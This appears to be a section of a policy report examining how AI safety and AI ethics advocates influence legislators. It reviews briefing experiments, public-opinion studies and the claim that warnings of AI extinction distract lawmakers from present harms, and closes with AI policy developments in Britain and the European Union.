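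Zelizer found that briefings had their largest effect on legislators who already leaned towards a bill, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would suggest. Legislators who were unlikely to support a bill stayed unconvinced, so briefings made the two groups more polarised. An adviser who briefs a whole parliament about AI may therefore win over members who were already uneasy about it without persuading the sceptics.

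Zelizer combined this experiment with a replication the following year and found that sharing an office with a briefed colleague had nearly 80% of the effect of being briefed. Officemates were influenced on bills that reached the floor but not on those that failed in committee, perhaps because legislators ask a colleague only when they have to vote. If AI briefings also influence officemates, a count of meetings understates how many lawmakers a campaign reaches.

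Veterans' bills were an unusually good subject for briefings. Few people oppose helping veterans, and only one of the 16 bills received any votes against it. The legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs, and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so Zelizer had little competition for legislators' attention. AI safety and ethics researchers in Washington have to compete with each other's allies and with some of the world's richest companies.

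### The same facts from a lobbyist

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether it matters who briefs legislators. The experiment took place in the same legislature in March 2016 and covered another 16 bills for veterans. The caucus staffer briefed some members, while an outside advocate gave others the same information. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who was well known in the legislature.

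| Experiment | Who gave the briefing | Cosponsored without a briefing | Cosponsored with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | Caucus staffer | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Camp and colleagues | Caucus staffer | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Camp and colleagues | Outside advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% |

The 26.7% figure overstates the staffer's influence because chance gave the groups different mixes of bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated the staffer's effect at about 4 percentage points and found no significant effect for the advocate. They conclude that policy information can influence legislators, but that legislators are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist.

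The evidence for that difference is weak because the advocate's figure comes from only 96 legislator-bill pairs. A rough calculation from the raw shares does not rule out that he raised cosponsorship by about 4 points, as much as the staffer did.

Their other three experiments took place in a northern state between 2016 and 2018. Lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about student aid and building grants and asked them to post their support on Twitter. In the first two experiments, legislators who got an information sheet posted slightly less often than those who got only the request (1.4% versus 2.9% in the first, 2.4% versus 3.4% in the second). In the third, nobody in either group posted. With so few posts, the experiments could have detected only a fairly large effect.

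If legislators do trust staff more, a fellow has an advantage over a visiting adviser with the same facts. A comparison of meetings would then understate how much AI safety donors gained by paying for fellows and how much AI ethics groups lost by relying on outside briefings. However, legislators may not think of a privately funded fellow as one of their staff. Zelizer worked for a caucus of the legislature itself and had no donor with a stake in the bills.

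Camp and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments by other researchers. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, published by Grose and others in 2022, lobbying legislative staff about an education budget item raised legislators' public support for the item by 12 points. The lobbying worked when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner but not when they met in the capitol. This makes it somewhat more plausible that Sam Altman's dinner with lawmakers in 2023 helped him, as Sarah West suspected, although a state budget item is a much smaller request than a new system of AI regulation.

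### Whether the public leads Congress on AI

Legislators also hear about AI from people who are not trying to brief them. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the AI hashtag, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to find the messages and articles about innovation, ethics or competition between countries. He then examined whether members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

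This is a study of timing, not an experiment. The table shows how many more messages Congress sent in a week when the public's messages rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real connection.

| Subject | Usual congressional messages a week | Additional messages | Increase | p-value |
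|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In a separate analysis, Schiff tested whether one group's messages predicted another's over the following two weeks. Public messages explained about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no comparable influence on the public. He concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but played no special role in drawing its attention to ethics.

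Schiff's conclusion about ethics is weaker than his conclusion about AI in general. The estimate for ethics was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The estimate for innovation was, by a modest margin, but both are so imprecise that the true effects could be equal. The overall increase may also be smaller than 22.4%, a figure based on an average of 6.66 messages a week. Congress's 1,477 messages over three years average about 9.5 a week, which would make an increase of 1.49 about 16%. Schiff also warns that outside events could have prompted both the public and Congress to write.

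"The public" here means people who used an AI hashtag before most of the population had reason to. Only about 5% of their messages mentioned ethics, but many of them probably worked in technology or invested in it, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary voters thought about biased software.

The most surprising result is that ethics still rose quickly in Congress's AI messages, from almost none at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, overtaking innovation. If ordinary Twitter users didn't cause this rise, then researchers, journalists, civil rights groups or members such as Yvette Clarke may have. Schiff did not track experts' messages, so his data cannot show which of them was responsible. But AI ethics researchers evidently did not need a mass following for Congress to discuss their subject.

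Schiff had no separate category for existential risk. He lists safety as one of the topics under ethics, and he notes that an "AI safety" framing became more popular later. His keyword counts therefore can't show whether Congress would have responded the same way to AI safety researchers' concerns.

### An untested message

No published experiment seems to have tested extinction warnings on legislators or other officials. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the weakest theme in its message tests on the general public, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British public trial in which human extinction did worst. But legislators may react differently, since they can question experts such as Geoffrey Hinton at the Capitol and have more power than the public to act on the problem.

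Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conference paper on a conjoint experiment about AI in South Korea's National Assembly. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices. The method suits questions about the design of a law, such as who should enforce it. It could also test whether legislators prefer a law aimed at discrimination to one aimed at loss of control.

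Research ethics may be one reason why nobody has published an experiment on how legislators respond to warnings of human extinction. Zelizer argued that an experiment on legislators can harm the public if it changes policy, so he got the approval of party leaders and used only bills with broad bipartisan support. A researcher who wanted to send an extinction warning to half of a parliament would find it hard to meet that standard, and each side in the AI debate would have reason to call the other's message misleading.

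An advocacy group could run such a test more easily, since it sends these messages anyway. ControlAI could randomly choose whether each of its next few hundred emails opens with the warning from famous scientists, the break-ins of 2026, or a present harm such as a wrongful arrest, and then ask every recipient to support the same bill. An ethics group could send its own versions at the same time. The comparison should include everyone who got an email, even those who never answered, and track for a year or more who asks questions in Parliament, sponsors amendments and votes for them.

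## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

AI ethics researchers who make the distraction claim predict that the more a legislature hears about human extinction, the less it will do about discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. Their prediction depends on four premises:

1. Legislators have limited attention.
2. Existential risk takes up some of it.
3. That attention would otherwise have gone to the present harms of AI.
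4. The loss leads to weaker rules against those harms.

The claim fails if any of these is false. For example, legislators might find time to discuss extinction by taking it from a hearing on China, or they might spend fewer hours on bias and still pass a strong law against it.

### The argument for distraction

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House adviser, summed up the concern in 2023. He said in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Congress had an extremely limited attention span for technology, and that people had the sense that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention".

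In his version, crowding out can happen even if no senator stops caring about bias. If Congress passes only one large AI law in ten years, whatever that law leaves out has to wait for the next one. This fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which opportunities to pass a law are usually brief.

Deborah Raji was more worried about the remedies. She told Politico that the focus on existential dangers would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies and distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Requiring a licence to train frontier AI, for instance, would not help someone who was wrongly refused a flat because of a cheap scoring program.

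Extinction may also get attention because it makes a better story. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

Some critics add that the distraction benefits technology companies. *Nature*'s editors argued in June 2023 that talk of AI destroying humanity serves the companies' agenda and weakens regulation. But companies can also use the claim that such talk is a distraction, since a company that fears costly rules for frontier AI has good reason to prefer that lawmakers focus on other problems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, count Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who wanted current problems to get full attention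 and who doubted the more futuristic predictions.

### The replies

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks while they consider AI's other effects. That may be true of analysts, but they don't decide how a committee divides its time between the two.

A better reply is that worries about AI reinforce each other. A legislator drawn to the subject by a warning about extinction may then learn about wrongful arrests, and audits or liability rules can help with both problems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), written by a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in response to *Nature*'s editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

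Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction argument in the most detail. They reconstruct it as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it lets companies turn public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.

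For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. They also point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported.

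Their example from California is weaker than it looks. The veto shows that the catastrophic-risk bill failed, but legislators had already spent time on it, and time is what the distraction claim is about. Swoboda and colleagues also leave limited attention out of their reconstruction and only deal with it afterwards, by saying that attention is not always zero-sum. That makes the argument easier to refute than Venkatasubramanian's version. (One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.)

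They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data could be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about loss of control, so a regulator with a fixed budget would have to choose between the two concerns.

Much of the disagreement over distraction is about the size of the risks. Even if talk of extinction were shown to draw legislators' attention away from present harms, whether that was a mistake would depend on how likely extinction is. Any time spent on a negligible risk is wasted, but if the chance were 10%, most people would want legislators to spend some time on it, even if that left less for other problems. A committee that spends its spring on deepfakes likewise has less time for loss of control.

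At least one prominent critic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. Narayanan, who took part in one of the Senate's AI forums, separated the effect of extinction talk on individual opinions from its effect on the coalitions that lobby for policies, and thought events had not borne out either worry. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other, even though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

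### Three experiments on the public

Experiments can test the part of the argument about individual opinions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online in 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 different people.

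Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing particular problems, how likely those problems were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

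The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses, which raises the chance of a false positive.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
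| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about its immediate harms. In the February study, it also made them rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, as we would expect if worries about AI reinforce each other. In the June study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but about equal in impact.

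Only the May result supports the distraction claim. After reading about extinction, participants rated the likely impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the largest change on that scale. The change narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment, and the June study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from June's published figures gives a range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small loss of concern is still possible. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.16 points, which would hardly matter.

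Half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the difference could also reflect nationality. The main results don't separate the two countries.

Five headlines are also very little exposure. People who read them once, minutes before answering questions, may react differently from people who have been hearing about extinction for three years. The control group read nothing, so some of the effects could come from reading about AI rather than from reading about extinction.

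In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present ones, a more careful description of the finding than the paper's title.

### Which warnings mobilise people

People may worry about a risk without acting on it. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The messages included three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across all respondents.

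The jobs theme ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. Forced choices like these are good for ranking messages but show only relative strength, so a message can finish last and still persuade many people. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence can also give a whole theme a poor result, as happened with mental health. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

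This test is only limited reassurance for ethics researchers. It included no messages about discrimination or surveillance, and messages about inequality, the theme closest to their work, also did badly. Messages about job losses and children's safety did best, so a campaign designed around public opinion could neglect biased hiring software as much as extinction.

Staff of campaigning and advocacy organisations wrote the paper. They want the public to demand rules that reduce AI risks up to and including extinction, and they advise talking about jobs and children to get those rules. Safety campaigners who followed this advice would raise present harms with legislators more often, which is the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. Ethics researchers might still object that the resulting rules would be designed for a different problem.

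*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. If extinction never got much public attention, it can't have drawn much away from other harms.

### Why public concern does not settle a committee's schedule

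Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every risk highly, but a committee chair with time for one hearing has to choose a subject, even if the chair is now more worried about everything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but as leaving open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

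A committee's time for AI isn't fixed either, since a chair can hold more hearings on it and fewer on something else. This makes it hard to agree on what would count as crowding out. In an invented example, a legislature holds 10 hearings on AI in one year, 6 of them about discrimination. After a series of warnings about extinction, it holds 40 in a year, 15 of them about discrimination. The number of hearings on discrimination has risen from 6 to 15, but their share has fallen from 60% to 37.5%.

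A safety researcher could point to the nine additional hearings on discrimination, and an ethics researcher could point to the lower share. Which of them is right depends on what the legislature would have done without the warnings. If it would have held the same 10 hearings as before, the warnings added nine hearings on discrimination. If ChatGPT would have led to 40 hearings anyway, with 60% still about discrimination, there would have been 24 on discrimination, so the warnings reduced the number by nine.

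The right measure also depends on what the hearings are for. The number of hearings matters more if each one gives staff the information they need to write a bill, but the share probably matters more if hearings compete for one place on the Senate's calendar.

### Early indicators of attention

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis from late 2023. Its author, who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the safety side, looked for signs of distraction in policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and funding, and compared AI with environmentalism.

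The policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, although it came after months of warnings about extinction. Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on subjects such as workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. But at the British government's AI summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risks were related to existential risk. The organisers replied that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

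The search data covered 14 topics, including individual ethics researchers, their organisations and some of the harms they study. Eleven of these were searched for more after the spring of 2023 than in the months before. The author then tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally, and estimated that interest in existential risk increased searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and reduced searches for copyright and "AI ethics". The effect on the other ten topics was unclear. The author named only copyright as a topic that existential risk may have crowded out, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative (95% confidence interval −0.24 to −0.02 standard deviations).

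None of these estimates is very reliable, because they assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search. The release of a new model or a public dispute could easily have affected both. For example, many people who looked up Bender that spring were probably reading about her reply to the pause letter.

Ethics researchers also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, though some new followers may have been interested only in the dispute and not in the harms. The funding evidence is more concrete. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work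 on AI's present harms.

However, foundations plan their grants months ahead, and some may have given more because they feared extinction was getting too much attention. In that case, the grants would be a response to distraction rather than evidence against it.

Comparing AI with environmentalism, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from habitat loss, adds little. As the analysis points out, many people in AI care about either extinction or present harms and dismiss the other, but few environmentalists treat climate change and habitat loss that way.

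All of these indicators also stop in 2023, and only the bills measure what legislators did.

### Counting hearings, bills and speeches

No published count appears to break down hearings, bills or parliamentary speeches by type of AI harm from before 2023 through 2026. Partial counts give limited support at best to the claim that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms.

The Senate held nine AI Insight Forums in 2023. Five covered subjects that ethics researchers often raise, such as work and privacy, and only the eighth, which was poorly attended, was about severe risks. Extinction therefore did not dominate the forums' programme, though it may have dominated the Senate's attention that autumn in other ways.

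Counting hearings by title can miss discussion of existential risk. None of the six "Oversight of AI" titles that Leach lists mentions extinction or loss of control, but Blumenthal spoke of extinction at the July 2023 hearing, "Principles for Regulation". Using the transcripts to count the minutes spent on each topic would be fairer.

At a hearing about China, members of the House talked about superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, thought the testimony had frightened many of the members. The time spent on superintelligence would probably otherwise have gone to competition with China, not to discrimination. The House roundtable of April 2026 covered existential danger and several present harms in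 a single session. One member also worried that an AI system might refuse to let American forces kill, according to Rep. Min's office. When a meeting covers so many subjects, each may get less time, but all of them are discussed.

Extreme risks, including extinction, seem to have taken little of American state committees' time. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared the risks in these committees' reports on AI with those in a collection of research papers, mostly on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant papers. Severe but unlikely scenarios appeared significantly less often in the reports than in the papers.

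That result is weaker than it sounds. The two sources differed overall (p = 0.015), but the test for individual risks was so lenient that about five of the 24 types would probably have passed it by chance. A committee's report also leaves out much of what its members discussed.

The obvious sources on bills are the trackers that lobbyists and lawyers use. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) has one section for civil liberties and consumer protection and another for restrictions on developers and deployers. A licence for frontier AI and a compulsory bias audit could both belong in the second section, so the size of each section would not show which camp's concerns were getting more attention. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* has the same problem because it sorts bills into five classes by purpose, such as workforce development.

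A database built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is more promising. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), it scores more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how fully they cover each of 24 types of risk. Good coverage requires clear references and several sentences on a risk, so a passing mention of bias or extinction would not be enough. Sorting the federal documents by date would show whether the number or share covering discrimination fell after the spring of 2023.

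Even that would be incomplete, because the database usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. A law against housing discrimination can protect a tenant from a biased algorithm without mentioning AI, but hardly any older law deals with loss of control. The database would therefore understate existing protection against present harms. It would also count a short agency memo the same as a major statute.

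The best baseline for speeches is Schiff's count of congressional Twitter messages, which ends in 2019. Nobody seems to have extended it to the period after the letters of 2023, or to have made a similar count for the UK Parliament or the European Parliament.

### Did Congress stop paying attention?

Venkatasubramanian's fear that Congress would lose interest has not come true so far. Legislators were still hearing about present harms two years later. In September 2025 Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution warned members of Congress about bias, discrimination and displaced workers (Turner Lee (2025)). That December a witness from Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, told a House committee about manipulation of consumers, abusive working conditions and environmental damage. These two examples do not show whether such testimony had become less common.

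He may still be right about legislation. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources saw only one AI safety bill with any chance of passing before 2027. Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune. If Congress can pass only one bill, a problem can get plenty of hearings and still be left out of the law.

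### Whether the rules became weaker

The fourth premise is the hardest to test because it requires comparing the rules legislators wrote with those they would otherwise have written. The most useful case is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal draft of June 2026. Under the draft, licensed private auditors would check how well large developers guard against cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The draft's definition of catastrophic risk covers certain deaths, serious injuries and major property damage (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), so a biased loan decision would not qualify.

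The draft would also override some state laws. Public Citizen complained that it stripped states of the power to respond to real harms and did nothing about discrimination in housing or employment. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the omission of civil rights "unacceptable". This looks very much like the outcome Venkatasubramanian feared, in which a federal law on catastrophe replaces state protections against everyday harms.

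But not all safety advocates accepted that bargain. According to Roll Call (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety-focused Alliance for Secure AI, praised the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed overriding state laws, which he thought did far more for child safety and consumers. Public Citizen's complaint was also too broad, if Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* is right that the draft would leave California's laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography in place.

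Investors and technology executives had their own reasons for wanting light federal rules to replace state laws, so the draft might have overridden the states even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Earlier drafts or the sponsors' correspondence could help settle whether such talk made a difference. If they showed that the sponsors cut a section on discrimination to make room for catastrophic risk, the distraction claim would have the kind of direct evidence it has lacked since 2023.

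## What each framing obtained in Britain and the European Union

If talk of extinction weakens the rules against present harms, the effect should be visible in Britain, where a prime minister took up AI safety researchers' concerns in 2023. Britain now has a well-funded institute that tests frontier AI, but neither safety nor ethics researchers have got the AI law they asked for. The European Union passed one law with duties that suit each group, then postponed many of the duties that ethics researchers wanted.

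### Sunak, the laboratories and Bletchley

On 29 March 2023, within days of the pause letter, the British government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. AI ethics researchers commonly raise most of these concerns, but ministers gave regulators no new legal duty to act on them. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

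On 24 May, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Downing Street's account listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. Six days later, all three executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Expert framing and industry pressure are impossible to separate here, because the people who warned Sunak ran the companies he might have regulated.

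Sunak's government had already set aside £100 million for a taskforce on large general-purpose models, partly to build Britain's own capability. In June ministers chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, an investor, had recently written in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". By September, within six months of the pause letter, the group had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and had one of the letter's best-known signatories, Yoshua Bengio, on its advisory board.

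The AI summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. Representatives of 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", in which they also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights. But most of the roundtables on risk dealt with existential dangers. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained to Sunak that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while favouring large companies. A few groups that work on present harms, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, received invitations, so the dispute was more about balance than total exclusion.

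The AI minister from the other main party, Labour's Kanishka Narayan, later came close to agreeing with the protesters. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) for 25 February, he praised Bletchley as a moment of British leadership but called it "a very insular, elite conversation". He contrasted the 250,000 participants at a summit in India, from which he had just returned, with the 250 or so he thought had been at Bletchley. He was glad that governments had moved on from "super long-term risk" to child safety and violence against women.

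The safety researchers' framing best explains what Sunak's guests discussed at Bletchley, but it doesn't explain why he passed no law, because many of those researchers wanted binding rules. Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and the companies agreed to voluntary testing, which suited them. Electoral politics probably mattered little, since few voters were choosing a party because of AI.

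### From safety to security

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, but only with the companies' cooperation. They can't fine a developer or stop a launch. The institute's first plans covered AI's effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October that the government had narrowed the institute's scope and dropped algorithmic bias from its agenda (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). Narayan, who was not yet a minister at the time of the change, gave the committee a second-hand explanation that AI had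 growing implications for national security and that the new name might also have helped to attract certain kinds of staff.

This is the British case closest to what the distraction claim predicts, because a public body gave up work on bias and kept its work on severe risks. But there is little sign that warnings about extinction caused the change. Kyle made it three days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and the Trump administration was hostile to work on bias. The government's wish to stay close to Washington and the security services' interest in AI explain the timing better.

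Britain's AI Security Institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept most of its safety work. It still runs a fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The institute's budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million a year that its American counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

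### The bill that did not arrive

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Rijo (2026) pointed out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that no such bill had appeared more than two years later, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 didn't list one.

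Ethics researchers would not have gained much from the shelved bill, which was designed around the safety researchers' subject. Birtwistle told the committee that ministers had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which he expected to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. The government did not write a bill about discrimination in its place.

The government's interest in growth is the most convincing explanation. Birtwistle listed signs of this interest: ministers had told regulators to support growth, promised to cut the cost of regulation to business by a quarter, and put a former Amazon executive in charge of the competition authority. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a legal reform charity, said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) for the early afternoon of 17 December that the phrase "human rights" did not appear in the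 government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. She said the plan does mention protecting vulnerable people, but with a warning that this must not get in the way of growth.

None of this shows that a company asked ministers to drop the bill. Companies had plenty of chances to ask in their hundreds of meetings with ministers, but ministers who wanted data centres and investment may have dropped it without being asked.

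Administrative delay also played some part. In 2023 a Commons committee asked the government to work out where existing law failed to cover AI. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the current science committee, asked Narayan in February 2026 whether anyone had finished this work, he said he had not seen a single review of the gaps and described one his department had found in online safety law. But Labour had a large majority and could have found time for a bill it cared about. That majority is also why electoral politics explains Labour's promise of a bill better than its decision to drop it.

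Ethics and privacy campaigners also saw existing legal protections weakened. Silkie Carlo of the privacy group Big Brother Watch told the committee that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had "decimated" protections against automated decisions by removing the assumption that such decisions were forbidden (Computer Weekly, *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*). Narayan cited the same Act as a safeguard when a peer asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. Both descriptions are partly true, since the Act attaches conditions to automated decisions but permits more of them than before.

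Child protection made more progress than either camp's general programme. Narayan told the committee that the government was making developers criminally liable for models able to create child sexual abuse material. It was also seeking powers to bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which already covered some of them. He and the technology secretary had met families whose children's deaths were linked to online services other than chatbots. AI ethics researchers have long worked on harms like these, but the families and the political risk of ignoring them seem a more likely cause of the new rules than anything researchers published.

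### Whom the human rights committee heard

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has up to six members from each house of Parliament. It opened its inquiry into AI in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. The table lists witnesses named in its transcripts, in Computer Weekly's report, on the inquiry's web page (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*) and by Lord Alton, who chaired the hearings (Alton (2025), in *joint committee on human rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*).

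| When | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute; Ravi Naik, a data rights solicitor |
| Autumn 2025 | Ada Lovelace Institute; Responsible AI UK; Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster; Big Brother Watch; Glitch, an anti-discrimination charity; Privacy International |
| December 2025 | JUSTICE; Garden Court Chambers; the Law Society; the academics Roman Yampolskiy and Ethan Mollick |
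| January 2026 | LawZero, Bengio's safety research non-profit; Locai Labs, a British AI company; Good Tech Advisory, a consultancy; Google |
| February 2026 | The regulators for online safety, data protection and equality; Meta; Microsoft; Kanishka Narayan |

Of the 23 witnesses, only Yampolskiy and LawZero's Iulian Serban clearly came from AI safety research. About half were lawyers, rights campaigners or ethics researchers. Four worked for AI companies, a far smaller share than at Blumenthal's Senate hearings. The committee's special adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham, who could influence the inquiry for much longer than any witness.

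Much as one would expect from that list, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting a remedy. It cited software that profiles prisoners in ways that affect minorities most and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason. The committee thought the law put too much responsibility on organisations that use AI and too little on the companies that build it.

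The data protection regulator told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee still called for an AI bill, with tougher duties for riskier systems, advance approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights, and one independent regulator.

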